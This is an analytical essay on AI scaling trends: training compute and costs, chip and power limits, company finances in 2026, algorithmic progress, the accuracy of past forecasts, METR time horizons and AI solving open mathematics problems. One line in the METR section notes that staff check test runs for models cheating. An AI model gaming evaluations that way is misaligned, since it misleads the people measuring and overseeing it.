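Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.5, or about 5, which matches the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the increase came from spending more and one quarter from better performance per dollar. This split is only rough because the growth rates cover different periods. Earlier estimates of cost growth were lower. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) implies growth of about 2.8-fold a year for the largest models, and a study of 45 leading models by Epoch AI found 2.4-fold. Even at the lowest of these rates, costs more than doubled each year, so investment did not dry up.

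Carey also calculated when the largest training run would match the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. His middle estimate was 7 million petaflops-days, which he thought the trend would reach within three and a half years. Seven years after he wrote, Grok 4's training used about 5.8 million. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, so little follows from this about Grok 4's intelligence. But it shows how much compute can grow even on a slower trend than the one Carey thought unaffordable.

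### The rising price of a better score

Another argument against continued growth was that each improvement in accuracy needs much more compute than the last. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) first argues this from theory. Deep learning works best when a network has more weights than training examples, so the number of weights has to grow with the number of examples, n. The compute needed for training grows with the number of weights times the number of examples, or n². In general, error falls no faster than 1/√n, so halving it takes at least 4 times as many examples and at least 16 times as much compute.

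Compute needs grew even faster in practice. The group collected 1,058 papers and found that on ImageNet compute had grown with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute. A second measure, based on the hardware and training time that papers reported, gave a power of about 14. The best error rate for a network's first guess was then 11.5%. Reaching 5% would mean dividing the error by 2.3, which would take 2.3¹⁴, or more than 100,000, times as much compute. The group estimated that such a run would cost about $100 billion. A different curve that fitted the data about equally well gave $10¹⁹, far more than the world's yearly output.

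*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, a popular version published in IEEE Spectrum, said that recent gains might suggest an error of 5% by 2025. Mind Matters (2021) quotes its warning that training such a system would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

The target was a poor one because ImageNet has so many wrong labels that a network can probably get below 5% error only by reproducing many of them. The compute was more attainable than the price suggested. Thompson's projection amounts to about 10²⁸ operations, and Grok 4 used a twentieth of that. Companies increased compute this far to train language models that do many tasks, rather than to label photographs slightly better.

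Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay $100 billion for a better image classifier. They predicted that progress would stall unless researchers found much more efficient methods, which researchers did. But they were wrong to measure the value of compute by the gain on a fixed test. Lohn and Musser noted that the largest systems moved from images to games and then to language as each earlier task approached its ceiling. A bigger system can still earn more money than a smaller one even as returns on one benchmark shrink.

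Still, spending more on computing does bring diminishing returns. A later CSET report calculated that increasing a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would raise the share of programming problems a model solved from about 65% to 75%, and that $1 billion would raise it only to about 80%. Researchers had already beaten those figures by using existing models more cleverly. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that disappointed many users. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 was better evidence for a slowdown than any of the budget calculations, because OpenAI had paid for the compute and got less than it wanted.

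### Chips, power, data and delay

Lohn and Musser thought chips might run out before money did. They estimated generously that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. On trend, training one model at the end of 2025 would have required all of those chips for three years, and having ten times as many would have delayed this point by only a year. They also worried about engineering, because the largest models no longer fit on one chip and the chips have to keep exchanging results, which slows them down. Megatron-Turing, a language model from 2021, ran on 4,480 graphics processors, with each copy spread over 280 of them. Some experts doubted that anyone could go much further.

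Both limits moved. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. A data centre can divide its chips among many jobs, so this figure isn't the size of a single training run, but it is far above 4,480.

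In 2024 Epoch AI returned to the question of limits in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, or about 4,000-fold between 2024 and 2030. That is faster than the peak growth of mobile phone use, which doubled each year, and of genome sequencing, which grew 3.3-fold a year. The paper considered four possible obstacles: electric power, chip manufacturing, the supply of training data, and what it called the latency wall. This last limit exists because a network must finish one adjustment of its weights before it starts the next, and signals take time to pass through its layers and between chips. More chips can process more examples per step, but they cannot remove that delay.

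Two years later, Epoch AI still thinks the growth trends can continue through 2030. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, and companies can build one that size in about two years. Meta's Hyperion site should have more than twice the computing capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

Chips look like a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Training compute grows by twice that 2.5-fold factor, so the largest run's share of the world's capacity doubles every year. If the share were 1% today, it would reach 100% in less than seven years, and companies also need chips to serve their customers. Growth in supply is uneven, though. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing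 power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

The limit on training data used to be how much text existed, and is now how much data companies will pay for. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay from June 2026, describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year by hiring lawyers, consultants and other specialists to write examples and marking schemes for models. Models also produce their own training data by attempting problems whose answers a program can check, which loosens the limit wherever checking is easy.

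Epoch AI has since pointed to another obstacle, training time. In *Longest training run*, it finds that companies have lengthened their runs by about 1.4-fold a year. It expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, and extending them beyond that length would not make economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

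None of these studies accounted for a company choosing to delay a training run. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next large run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and the quality of its alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the old or the new start date. Six weeks is about a quarter of the current doubling time, so the delay barely affects the trend.

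### Whether results still pay for the next round

In the 2010s, companies such as Google paid for AI research out of profits from other products. By 2026 AI itself brought in large sums, most clearly at Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a November 2 securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue therefore exceeded all spending on computing, including computing for research. The Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság reports in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) that serving paying users took only 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half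 of the year. Training, research and free users took most of the rest.

Even so, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. Revenue growth was 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second.

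OpenAI depends much more on investors. According to Világgazdaság, it may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, a shortfall about 80% larger than earlier forecasts, on expected revenue of $35 billion. That would mean spending more than two dollars for each dollar it earned. It could afford to because it had closed a $122 billion funding round in the spring, which Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #162* (2026) mentions. OpenAI's past results still attract investment for the next round of spending, but they do not yet bring in enough revenue to cover it.

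Borrowing has also grown. Companies issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. The giant cloud and data-centre companies issued $279 billion of it, over two and a half times their total for 2025. Lenders have started to distinguish between borrowers. In three months, the extra interest they demanded for the risk of default rose by 1.8 percentage points for Oracle and 5.6 for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). It was concerned that trouble at one company could spread to others. That could interrupt the investment loop even if the models kept improving and customers kept paying.

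The Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted toward technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn years from now, so the fall is weak evidence about whether AI is profitable today. It matters more as a threat to companies that need outside money, such as OpenAI and CoreWeave. A long slump would hurt them well before it hurt Google.

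Carey assumed that a company could spend no more than its research budget. That was reasonable in 2018, but he did not foresee that AI would earn enough, or seem likely to earn enough, for companies to spend more. Money could still run short, and in late 2026 a shortage would more likely begin with lenders losing confidence than with companies reaching a fixed limit.

### Better methods and smaller runs

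Most of the estimates above assume that outsiders know roughly how much compute companies use. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cast doubt on this by publishing data on the company's models in response to similar data from OpenAI. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent growth in what models can do had come mainly from algorithmic progress, and that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

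Kaplan's comparisons show one way this can happen. Companies first train a language model to predict text, which they call pretraining, and measure its errors as pretraining loss. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) lists some of his figures, in which the ability score combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
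|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three OpenAI models predict text about equally well, but their ability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores lower than o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so not all of the difference is algorithmic. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ operations includes reinforcement learning compute, citing a clarification by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder. A reply to that post points out that the limit was stated for "most" models, so the largest, such as Fable and Mythos, could have used more.

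Outsiders had already found fast algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Their method, explained in Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, places models on a single scale of ability and combines their scores with estimates of training compute. A statistical analysis then estimates how much of the improvement more compute can explain and attributes the rest to better software. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, each contributes about half of the improvement.

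Overestimated compute would distort this split only if the error had grown over time. If outsiders had always guessed twice the true figure, their estimate of the growth rate would still be correct. But if they assumed fivefold growth while Anthropic's runs grew more slowly, they credited compute with gains that came from better methods, and the sixfold estimate is too low for Anthropic. Kaplan's statement suggests this happened, but it comes from one company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Anthropic also had some reason to keep the figures private, since competitors could learn from them what is possible.

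*The sample efficiency black hole* argues that models have hardly become better at learning from a given amount of data, and that companies have mostly given them more and better data. A person hears and reads perhaps 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). The essay also notes that models with openly available weights catch up with the leading ones within months, which is easier to explain if rivals can copy data from a model's answers than if the advantage lies in secret methods. A statistical method that counts every gain not due to compute as software progress would include gains from better data, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress may be data that companies bought.

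Spending on computing also pays for the development of better methods. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, a tiny part of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in a quarter. Much of the rest pays for experiments, including those that find the better methods. McCandlish also called compute an important foundation for research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Spending on the work that precedes the final training run can therefore grow rapidly even if the run itself grows more slowly.

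### Forecasts that count only compute

The best-known forecast based on compute is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, known as *Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, then how soon companies could supply it, allowing for better algorithms. Her central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that many of her premises held up remarkably well but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. Nobody can check the date until such an AI exists, but the calculation depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which early estimates put far below sixfold a year. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about 1.7-fold a year, and Thompson and colleagues found about 2.2-fold a year on ImageNet.

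Suppose some ability needs a million times today's effective compute, meaning operations multiplied by how efficiently the methods use them. The waiting time is then:

years = log(1,000,000) / log(yearly growth in compute × yearly growth in efficiency)

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Years to a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | none | 8.6 |
| 5-fold | 1.7-fold | 6.5 |
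| 5-fold | 6-fold | 4.1 |
| none | 6-fold | 7.7 |

A forecaster who counts only compute would expect to wait twice as long as one who also accepts the sixfold estimate. The last row shows that, with no growth in training compute, better methods would reach the same point sooner than compute alone, provided they kept improving at that rate without larger runs to test them on. McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the research into algorithms, so progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grew. A stall in training compute like that of 2018 to 2021, in the middle of which GPT-3 appeared, would therefore be weak evidence that AI progress had stalled.

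## Abilities since 2018: forecasts against results

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests, to test how well people could predict what AI systems would be able to do. Steinhardt had been one of the three researchers in Open Philanthropy's 2015 discussions and was by then a professor at Berkeley. Experienced forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave probabilities for a range of scores instead of a single number, so Steinhardt could also check how well they judged their own uncertainty.

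MATH has problems from American high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to chemistry. The third benchmark measures how accurately an image recogniser identifies pictures altered to fool it, and the fourth tests recognition of what is happening in short videos.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
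| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Altered images (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Short videos (Something-Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both far out in the tails of the forecasts. The best MATH score in 2021 was about 7%, and the forecasters expected 52% by June 2025. Even that forecast startled Steinhardt, who wrote that the top of his own range might not have included 50%. Google's Minerva model reached 50% in 2022, three years before the forecast date.

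In 2021 the only MATH results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which did not yet use two techniques that later helped a great deal: writing out intermediate steps, and attempting each problem many times and taking the most common answer. Without the second technique, Minerva scored 33.6%, still far above the forecast. One participant pointed out, in a comment under *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the results, that Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. The participant thought 50.3% would very likely have been outside their own range even without the limit.

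Steinhardt at first believed that AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the contest's forecasters. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he scored several groups on the results of June 2023 and found that the experts had done fairly well. Their forecasts came from a tournament that began in June 2022, and many of them could therefore take Minerva's result into account.

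That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and specialists in various risks. Organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall.

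Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve. Asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils, the median superforecaster said 2035 and the median AI expert said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The same participants overestimated how fast carbon capture would grow, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

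### How far researchers moved their dates

Katja Grace and her colleagues repeated their 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers in 2022 and 2023, and another group ran a similar one in 2019. In every survey, both groups asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, though the 2019 group defined it slightly differently.

| Survey | Answers | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
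| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

Researchers' forecast date barely moved for six years, which included GPT-3 and most of the growth in compute after AlphaGo. It then moved 13 years in the one year between a survey held just before ChatGPT's release and another held just after GPT-4's. Being able to talk to a model themselves seems to have changed researchers' minds more than rising benchmark scores did.

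Researchers' forecasts did not become more consistent. In 2023 they still put the date by which machines could do every job at 2116, 69 years after the date they gave for every task. In 2016 the gap had been 77 years.

Some of the narrower forecasts from 2016 now look much too late. Researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam competitors around 2050. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student had scored 90. Researchers also expected AI to prove theorems worth publishing in top journals around 2059, a forecast that was wrong by more than thirty years.

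### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and public concern about AI for the coming year. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports 421 respondents. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors*, took part and later published an account of her errors. She expected the combined yearly revenue of the leading AI companies to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it rose to about $30.5 billion. Cotra suspects that the starting figure was too low, which would make her error smaller but still leave her forecast too low.

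In January 2026 Cotra made a new set of forecasts. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March her prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too conservative. She had also predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of theorems, she first counted this forecast as wrong, then decided that was less clear.

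Other people expected too much. The *AI 2027* scenario, which a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person months. The best public models have reached tasks that take a person about 27 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, which is still only about one working week.

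The State of AI Report has the longest public record of yearly AI forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions, which the report grades a year later. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Many were about particular events, such as a company doing something by a deadline, which are hard to predict from a general sense of how fast AI is moving.

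### Predictions that ran ahead of events

The best-known overestimate of the 2010s was about driverless cars. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in every car.

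Google's project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Brin was therefore about three years too early for a few people in one city, and at least a decade too early for most people. The technology works, but companies had to prove it safe in one city after another, and a car that crashed on even 1% of journeys would be too dangerous to use.

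Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, radiologists remain in demand. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department had grown by 55% by 2025, and American hospitals offered a record number of training places that year. Regulators have approved hundreds of programs that read scans, but most handle a single task, such as spotting a stroke, while radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and take legal responsibility. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

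The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a date for theorems that was decades too late, but they were too optimistic about laundry. They expected a robot to fold it as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and no robot could. By 2025 several companies had robots that folded clothes, but slowly.

These cases are less representative than the surveys, because executives selling cars had reasons to predict early dates and people remember the boldest claims. But they suggest that forecasters did not generally underestimate AI. Forecasters underestimated progress on tasks where a program works with text or symbols and can try again after a mistake, and overestimated it where a program has to handle physical objects or a failure would be serious.

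### Predictions of a plateau

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued in January 2018 that deep learning might be approaching a wall. He gave ten reasons, including that networks need enormous numbers of examples, perform poorly in situations unlike their training data, cannot distinguish causes from correlations, and are hard to trust. He recommended combining deep learning with older methods based on symbols and rules.

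GPT-3 weakened the first objection two years later, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, although it had needed a huge amount of text in training. Marcus published another essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in 2022. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from May 2026, he says the 2022 essay was about the limits of pure scaling, meaning larger networks with more data and nothing else. He attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run a model's code and check its answers.

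He has a point about scaling, as GPT-4.5 showed, and current systems rely on such tools. But the networks learned to write the code that the tools run, which is very different from the hand-built knowledge he had in mind. His prediction is also hard to score, because if any useful addition to a network counts as something other than deep learning, no progress could refute it.

The press predicted a plateau in November 2024. The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of each other that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company hoped and that rivals had similar trouble. They cited shrinking returns from pretraining and a shortage of new text. The reports were accurate, and the model was probably the one OpenAI released as GPT-4.5. But on December 20 OpenAI announced o3, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It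 solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

Robert Fortner had made the same mistake about speech recognition in 2010. He was right that one method had stopped improving, but he concluded that the whole field had stopped too.

### How METR measures the pace

Models now get nearly everything right on most benchmarks within a few years. METR, a nonprofit organisation in California that tests AI systems, therefore introduced a measure without a fixed ceiling, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length indicates how difficult the task is, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

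METR estimates it in four steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes:

1. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools for running code.
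3. A program scores the attempts, and staff look for cases in which the model cheated.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from task length and reads off where it crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Suppose h is one hour and k is 1. The model then has a 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 1 / (1 + ¼) = 80% chance of completing a 15-minute one. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

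In March 2025 the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of a little under an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At the earlier rate, a one-hour horizon would have reached only about seven hours by then.

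The new tasks were needed because the old ones had become too easy. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because so few tasks were long enough to make it fail (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR also warns against reading the horizon as the length of a job that AI can take over. The people it hires don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and an experienced colleague might need far less. The tasks also have clear goals and answers that a program can check, and the models did much worse when people judged their work as a whole. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but the chance varies from task to task. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded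 on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors could matter. If the human times were all off by as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes the times for short and long tasks by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed better people on the harder tasks, which the available data could not rule out.

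METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software tasks, but were growing about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

Models remain weak at tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models in its November tests to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

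### The same models at work

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published how often agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at work its researchers give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates from these figures that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes, and from Google's data that the length is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

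The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) look different at the 50% level:

| Length of task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to each month's two points, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are rough, because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. The October figure does agree with Naam's.

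Naam is therefore right that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks agents can handle, and that this length has grown slowly at high reliability. At 50% reliability, growth was much closer to METR's trend. Agents became able to do longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Researchers may also have given them harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

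### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from different benchmarks, so it doesn't rely on one set of tasks. Epoch assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the known scores. A model's score on a benchmark depends on its ability minus the benchmark's difficulty, following an S-shaped curve much like METR's.

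Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, while model B scores 90% and 50%. On the simplest version of the curve, B is 2.2 units better than A, and the hard test is 2.2 units harder than the easy one. A later model that scores 90% on the hard test is then 4.4 units better than A, even if it never takes the easy test. Benchmarks that overlap in this way can together cover many years of progress, although each is useful for only a few.

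Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests four measures for a change of pace by fitting both straight and bending lines to part of the data and checking which predicts the rest better. Three show strong evidence of acceleration: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The pace increased at about the time the press was reporting a plateau, and the timing suggests that reasoning models such as o1 and o3 contributed. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, finds that the Capabilities Index has risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as before, and that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold.

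The post expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. The 2026 results look mostly like a continuation of the faster trend that began around 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that public models alone could be read as a steady trend with one jump, at Claude Mythos. He sees further acceleration only when he includes models that Anthropic uses internally.

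The size of the change depends on the scale used to measure it, as it did for AlexNet. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much, so they cannot settle whether progress is accelerating. This objection is serious for the Capabilities Index, whose units have no meaning outside the statistical model that produces them. Time horizons are measured in hours, which are meaningful units, but nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as hard as going from ten to twenty.

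### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems make a good test because their answers cannot have leaked into the training data. Progress on such problems was slow but steady before AI had much effect. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some because people found old solutions. In early 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, interviewed for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, still thought that AI had not solved a problem that required real creativity.

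In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that these included 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one ranking, and that the average solution used about as much computing as three hours of a model's work. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, quotes the organisations behind the checking software as saying they have full confidence in it.

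djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 people or machines had resolved. The total for the previous six months was 32, more than for all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The earlier record for a single year was four. AI did not simply pick off conjectures that happened to be false, either. Counterexamples made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

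This is a discontinuity of more than 33 years by the method AI Impacts used to measure AlexNet's, which was three to six years. But AI's mathematical ability may not have suddenly begun to grow faster. If many famous problems are about equally hard, a steadily improving model will solve none of them for a long time and then many at once, much as Go programs passed all the professionals within two years.

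Knowing which problems the model failed to solve would help decide between these explanations. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and more than 90% of them produced no result worth releasing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not released data on which problems these were. If the next model solves most of them, they were only slightly harder than the rest. If it solves few, the 2026 results may have used up the easier problems.

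## Whether past acceleration is a guide to the future pace

AI progress in the 2010s was faster than most researchers had expected, and people often conclude that it will surprise everyone again. This argument combines three predictions, and each needs its own evidence:

- The trend will continue. Good evidence would be a long record of steady growth, plus a reason to think that money, chips and new ideas will keep arriving at the same rate.
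- Progress will speed up again. A steady trend, however long, is no reason to expect a steeper one. This prediction needs a mechanism that makes growth itself faster, and data that show the mechanism at work.
- Forecasters will again be too slow. This prediction is about people rather than machines. It needs a record of forecasts with known outcomes, and a reason to think that forecasters have not yet corrected their error.

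Whether AI is improving fast, whether it is keeping up its past pace, and whether it is meeting experts' forecasts are separate questions. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete grows tenfold in a year, and experts forecast another tenfold increase for the next. If it then grows only eightfold, AI is still improving extremely fast, but its progress has slowed and the experts' forecast was too high.

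History best supports the first prediction. Training compute has doubled about every five to six months for some 15 years, except for a faster period before 2018 and a stall afterward. The 2010s support the second prediction less than they seem to, because the fast gains in speech recognition mostly brought error rates back toward an older trend after a stall. On the third prediction, surveyed researchers moved their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so they may already have corrected part of the old error.

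### A simple model of the investment loop

Whether the loop between results and investment speeds up or fades depends on how much each round of spending adds to the next. One equation covers all the cases:

dE/dt = k × E^g

E is yearly spending on AI, which starts at 1, and dE/dt is the rate at which it grows. The number k sets the initial rate, and each time E doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^g.

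If g is 1, doubling the spending doubles the amount added per year, so percentage growth stays the same and growth is exponential. If g is 0.5, doubling the spending adds only 1.41 times as much, so percentage growth falls. If g is 1.5, it adds 2.83 times as much, so percentage growth rises.

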